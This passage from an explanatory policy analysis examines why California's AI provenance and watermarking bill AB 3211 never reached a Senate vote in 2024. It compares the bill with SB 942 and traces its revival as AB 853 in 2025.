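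Jackson reported a related criticism from two former OpenAI employees, who wrote to Newsom that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though it claimed to follow most of the bill's requirements voluntarily. OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position. OpenAI was willing to accept AB 3211's requirement to add provenance data to images, since it already planned to do so voluntarily.

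## Why the Senate never voted, and how the outcome was read

AB 3211 was ready for a Senate vote during the last six days of the session. It returned to third reading on Monday, August 26, three days after Wicks's final amendments, and staff finished their analysis of the final text on the evening of August 27. CalMatters' history of the bill shows nothing more until Saturday, August 31, when the bill was moved to the inactive file at the request of Senator Lena Gonzalez, the Democratic majority leader.

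The Senate met at 1 p.m. that day. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2024) still listed AB 3211 on the third reading file, so senators could have voted on it. CalMatters' list of meetings where legislators discussed the bill includes the Assembly floor but not the Senate floor, which suggests that the Senate set it aside without debating it.

The Assembly passed AB 3211 in May, and neither house ever voted it down. *Rejected California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards Act (Bill No. AB 3211)* (2024), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, wrongly states that the Assembly rejected the bill on August 31. Bloomberg Law's *Comprehensive AI Watermarking Legislation Passed in California* (2024) is more accurate. It reports that the bill "failed to be considered" before the Legislature adjourned, though that was true only of the Senate floor.

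### What Gonzalez's request shows

The entry in the bill's history names Gonzalez but gives no reason. A senator who makes this kind of request may be acting for someone else, so the entry doesn't establish that she blocked the bill. On August 26, for example, Senator Steve Padilla asked to move another Assembly bill to the inactive file "at the request of the author", according to a floor transcript on CalMatters.

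Gonzalez made the same request for other measures, according to their histories on LegiPlex (2024). On August 30 she set aside AB 2886, which had cleared a Senate committee 15 to 0. On August 31 she set aside AB 3172, a bill on social media companies' liability for harm to children, and ACR 191, a resolution that had been waiting on third reading since June 5. The Assembly's majority leader, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, set aside a Senate bill in the same way that day, also according to LegiPlex.

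These examples suggest that majority leaders routinely cleared away measures that were not going to get a vote. If so, Gonzalez, other Senate leaders or Wicks herself may have made the decision on AB 3211.

Senators also used the inactive file to hold bills they still wanted to pass. The California Senate's agenda for August 31 includes AB 1113, which Senator John Laird put on the file in September 2023 and brought back in June 2024. It also includes AB 3261, a horse racing bill that went onto the file in July and had returned to third reading by August 29. Nobody could have expected to revive AB 3211 this way, because it went onto the file on the last day of a two-year session.

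On September 3, Wicks wrote on social media that it was unfortunate the Senate had not taken up her bill, which she said "was model policy for the rest of the nation", CalMatters (2024) reported. She planned to reintroduce it the next year. Her statement does not explain why the Senate never voted. It does make it unlikely that she had wanted to drop the bill, although she may have agreed to set it aside once she knew it would not get a vote.

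### Whether the bill had enough votes

A bill's supporters may avoid a floor vote if they expect to lose it. AB 3211 needed 21 votes, and the committee roll calls suggest that it could have won them. In the three Senate committees, 17 senators had voted for the bill at least once. One of them, Marie Alvarado-Gil, had since become a Republican. If she had withdrawn her support and the other 16 had kept theirs, Wicks would have needed five of the 15 Democrats who had not yet voted for the bill.

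Some of those Democrats may have had doubts. Laird and Anthony Portantino each recorded no vote when a committee they sat on approved the bill. Steven Bradford, one of the 16, voted yes in June but recorded no vote in the Appropriations Committee in August. But all of this happened before Wicks narrowed the bill on August 22, which should have made it easier to support. A shortage of votes is possible, but the roll calls do not point to one.

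### Lack of time

The Senate was certainly busy. On August 26, 559 bills were pending there and another 342 in the Assembly, according to *Last Week of California’s Legislative Session Brings Busy Schedules, Tight Deadlines* (Gillmore, 2024). Legislators had to deal with about 150 a day to finish. On August 31, Assembly bills on third reading still filled nearly 50 pages of the Senate's agenda.

AB 3211 also needed a concurrence vote in the Assembly. When the Senate passed another amended Assembly bill on August 28, the Assembly could not take it up until August 30 under its Rule 77, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2024). On that schedule, the Senate would have had to pass AB 3211 by August 29 for the Assembly to vote on August 31.

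The Assembly could probably have waived this rule. Several Assembly bills on the Senate's August 31 agenda had amendments dated August 28, so the 72-hour rule prevented a vote on them before the last day, and they could pass only if both houses voted that day. AB 3211 was in a better position, because senators could have voted on it earlier in the week.

A vote would not necessarily have taken long, either. In CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, a transcript of a morning session that week, Josh Becker presents his own AI labeling bill, SB 942, in a few sentences. Nobody asked to speak, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 34 to 2. It also approved the Assembly's changes to SB 1047, Scott Wiener's much more controversial AI safety bill, 29 to 9 without debate. But senators had already voted on earlier versions of both bills, so AB 3211 might have needed more discussion.

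The Senate also made time for another of Wicks's bills, AB 2243, on housing. That bill received new amendments on August 27, went back to the Housing Committee on August 28 and returned to the floor on August 29, while AB 3211 did not need to go back to committee.

Senate leaders had to choose between bills because the calendar was crowded, but that doesn't explain why they passed over this one. The crowded calendar is therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation, inferred from the schedule.

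### Overlap with SB 942

A more specific possibility is that legislators thought SB 942 had already dealt with AI labeling. Bloomberg Law described the two bills as similar, but that is not evidence that the similarity stopped AB 3211. The texts give a better idea of how much they overlapped. The table compares the final AB 3211, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), with SB 942 as Governor Newsom signed it on September 19, 2024:

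| | SB 942 | Final AB 3211 |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers covered | Those whose systems had more than 1 million monthly users | No minimum size, but only systems that could produce realistic content |
| Hidden information in AI-made content | Provider, system and version, time and a unique identifier | Synthetic origin and provider, plus the time and synthetic portions where feasible |
| Visible label | Providers had to offer users the option | Platforms had to show labels |
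| Public detection tool | Required, free of charge | Required, but could come from another company |
| Testing of marking methods | No requirement | Before release, with reports to the state |
| Companies licensing an AI system | Had to keep its ability to add hidden marks | No separate licensing rule |
| Sites hosting AI systems | No duties | Systems had to allow providers to add provenance data |
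| Large online platforms | No duties | Had to read and display provenance data, and label uploads without it |
| Cameras and recorders | No duties | Had to offer provenance data for genuine recordings |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | $100,000 per violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney General and local government lawyers | Department of Technology |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 |

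AB 3211 and SB 942 overlapped substantially for large AI companies. Both bills required them to put hidden information in images, audio and video, and to give the public a way to read it. SB 942 was stricter in some respects, since it required a unique identifier and made providers control how licensees used their systems. AB 3211 would also have covered smaller developers.

A large company would have had to follow both laws, which had different enforcers and penalties. One mark could probably have satisfied both, but AB 3211 had no clause explaining how the two laws would apply together. A senator could reasonably have wanted to settle that before passing a second law.

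SB 942, however, covered only one of the three steps in the original plan for AB 3211, the marking of AI-made content. It left out labels on platforms, so it did not require a social network to tell viewers about the information hidden in an AI-made picture. A suspicious viewer would have had to find the right company's detection tool and check the picture there. The bill also left out marks for camera recordings, so it did nothing to help photographers show that their work was genuine.

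Becker voted for AB 3211 in the Appropriations Committee on August 15, while his own bill was still moving through the Legislature, so at least at that point he did not regard the two as alternatives. The overlap between the bills gave senators a reason to let AB 3211 wait, but there is no direct evidence that they acted on it.

### Opposition from trade associations, and cost

The trade associations still objected mainly to AB 3211's rules for online platforms. SB 942, which passed, had no such rules. TechNet also sent its last letter against AB 3211 on August 26, the day the bill returned to third reading. Both facts fit the theory that industry opposition stopped AB 3211.

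But similar opposition, set out in TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), had failed in the Assembly, where nobody voted against a much stricter version of the bill. The industry was also more divided by late August than it had been in the spring, because OpenAI and Adobe were supporting the bill.

There is much better evidence that opposition hurt another AI bill that year, AB 2930 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have required developers to assess their systems for discrimination and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department. Discriminatory uses could have brought fines of $25,000 per violation. CalMatters reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and that nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it. The Senate Appropriations Committee limited the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan then withdrew it.

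Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Irvine, told CalMatters that the loss of AB 2930, the discrimination bill, reflected the power of technology companies in California politics. The remark would be awkward to apply to AB 3211, because OpenAI supported that bill but lobbied against AB 2930.

Cost is a weaker explanation. The estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year could have worried senators, but it had not stopped the bill in the Appropriations Committee, and the August rewrite should have reduced the cost. The cost might have mattered more to Newsom if the bill had reached him.

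### Attention on SB 1047

Scott Wiener's SB 1047 received more attention than any other AI bill that year, according to CalMatters. Dean Ball had already criticized this imbalance. One could infer that the argument over SB 1047 drew attention away from AB 3211.

The results for other bills make this doubtful. The Legislature sent Newsom more than a dozen AI bills, and CalMatters counted SB 942 among the session's "sleeper hits", which passed with much less publicity than SB 1047, so a bill could get a vote without much public attention. Less attention could even have helped AB 3211, since Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz were trying to draw attention to its problems.

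In private, the fight over SB 1047 might still have made it harder for Wicks to get time with legislators and lobbyists. This is speculation, and the number of other AI bills that passed is evidence against it.

### How journalists and the EU's envoy saw the result

CalMatters wrote that AB 3211, which never got a Senate vote, "sputtered out" despite support from companies including Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. That support made the failure more surprising, because technology companies often oppose new regulation. But these companies were mainly AI developers and software makers, and the groups representing large platforms had never dropped their opposition.

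Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, met the lawmakers who wrote AB 3211, AB 2930 and SB 1047 to encourage them to bring California's rules closer to the EU's AI Act. In the spring he told CalMatters that the three bills together would accomplish most of what the Act was meant to do.

That was a generous assessment of AB 3211, which dealt only with provenance and labeling and went further than the Act in some places. The assessment supports Wicks's claim that the bill could have been a model, at least in the view of one of the officials who had advised on it, but does not show that other states would have copied it.

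De Graaf praised California's lawmakers when the session ended, even though two of the three bills he had singled out had failed in the Legislature. He said lawmakers had succeeded in being world leaders in AI regulation that year, and pointed to another bill, on disclosing the data used to train AI models, as a sign that California and the EU were converging. Newsom later vetoed the third bill, SB 1047, a decision covered in IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes*, so none of the three became law that year.

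### Wicks's second attempt

Wicks returned in 2025 with AB 853, which Newsom signed on October 13. It built on Becker's SB 942 rather than creating a separate system. AB 853 left SB 942's rules for AI providers largely in place but postponed their start from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

The new law revived the main parts of AB 3211 that SB 942 had left out. As enacted, it set these dates:

- From January 1, 2027, large online platforms would have to check content for provenance data that followed widely adopted standards, tell users when it was available and let them inspect it. They could not knowingly strip it out where keeping it was technically feasible.
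- From the same date, sites hosting AI systems could not knowingly offer systems that failed to add the disclosures required by SB 942.
- Cameras and other recording devices first produced for sale in California from January 1, 2028, would have to offer hidden marks for genuine recordings, turned on by default.

AB 853 left out some of AB 3211's more burdensome duties. Platforms would not have to label every upload without readable data as having unknown provenance, which removed much of their work under the earlier bill. Manufacturers would not have to update older cameras, and AI providers would not have to report to the Department of Technology on how well their marks survived testing.

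The success of AB 853 makes it unlikely that the Legislature objected in 2024 to the basic idea of regulating platforms and cameras, although the November election changed its membership. The new bill dealt with two of the practical problems in AB 3211, its overlap with SB 942 and its broad labeling duty for platforms. Those problems may be why AB 3211 never got a vote. But Wicks would have had good reason to fix them anyway, since SB 942 was already law when she tried again.
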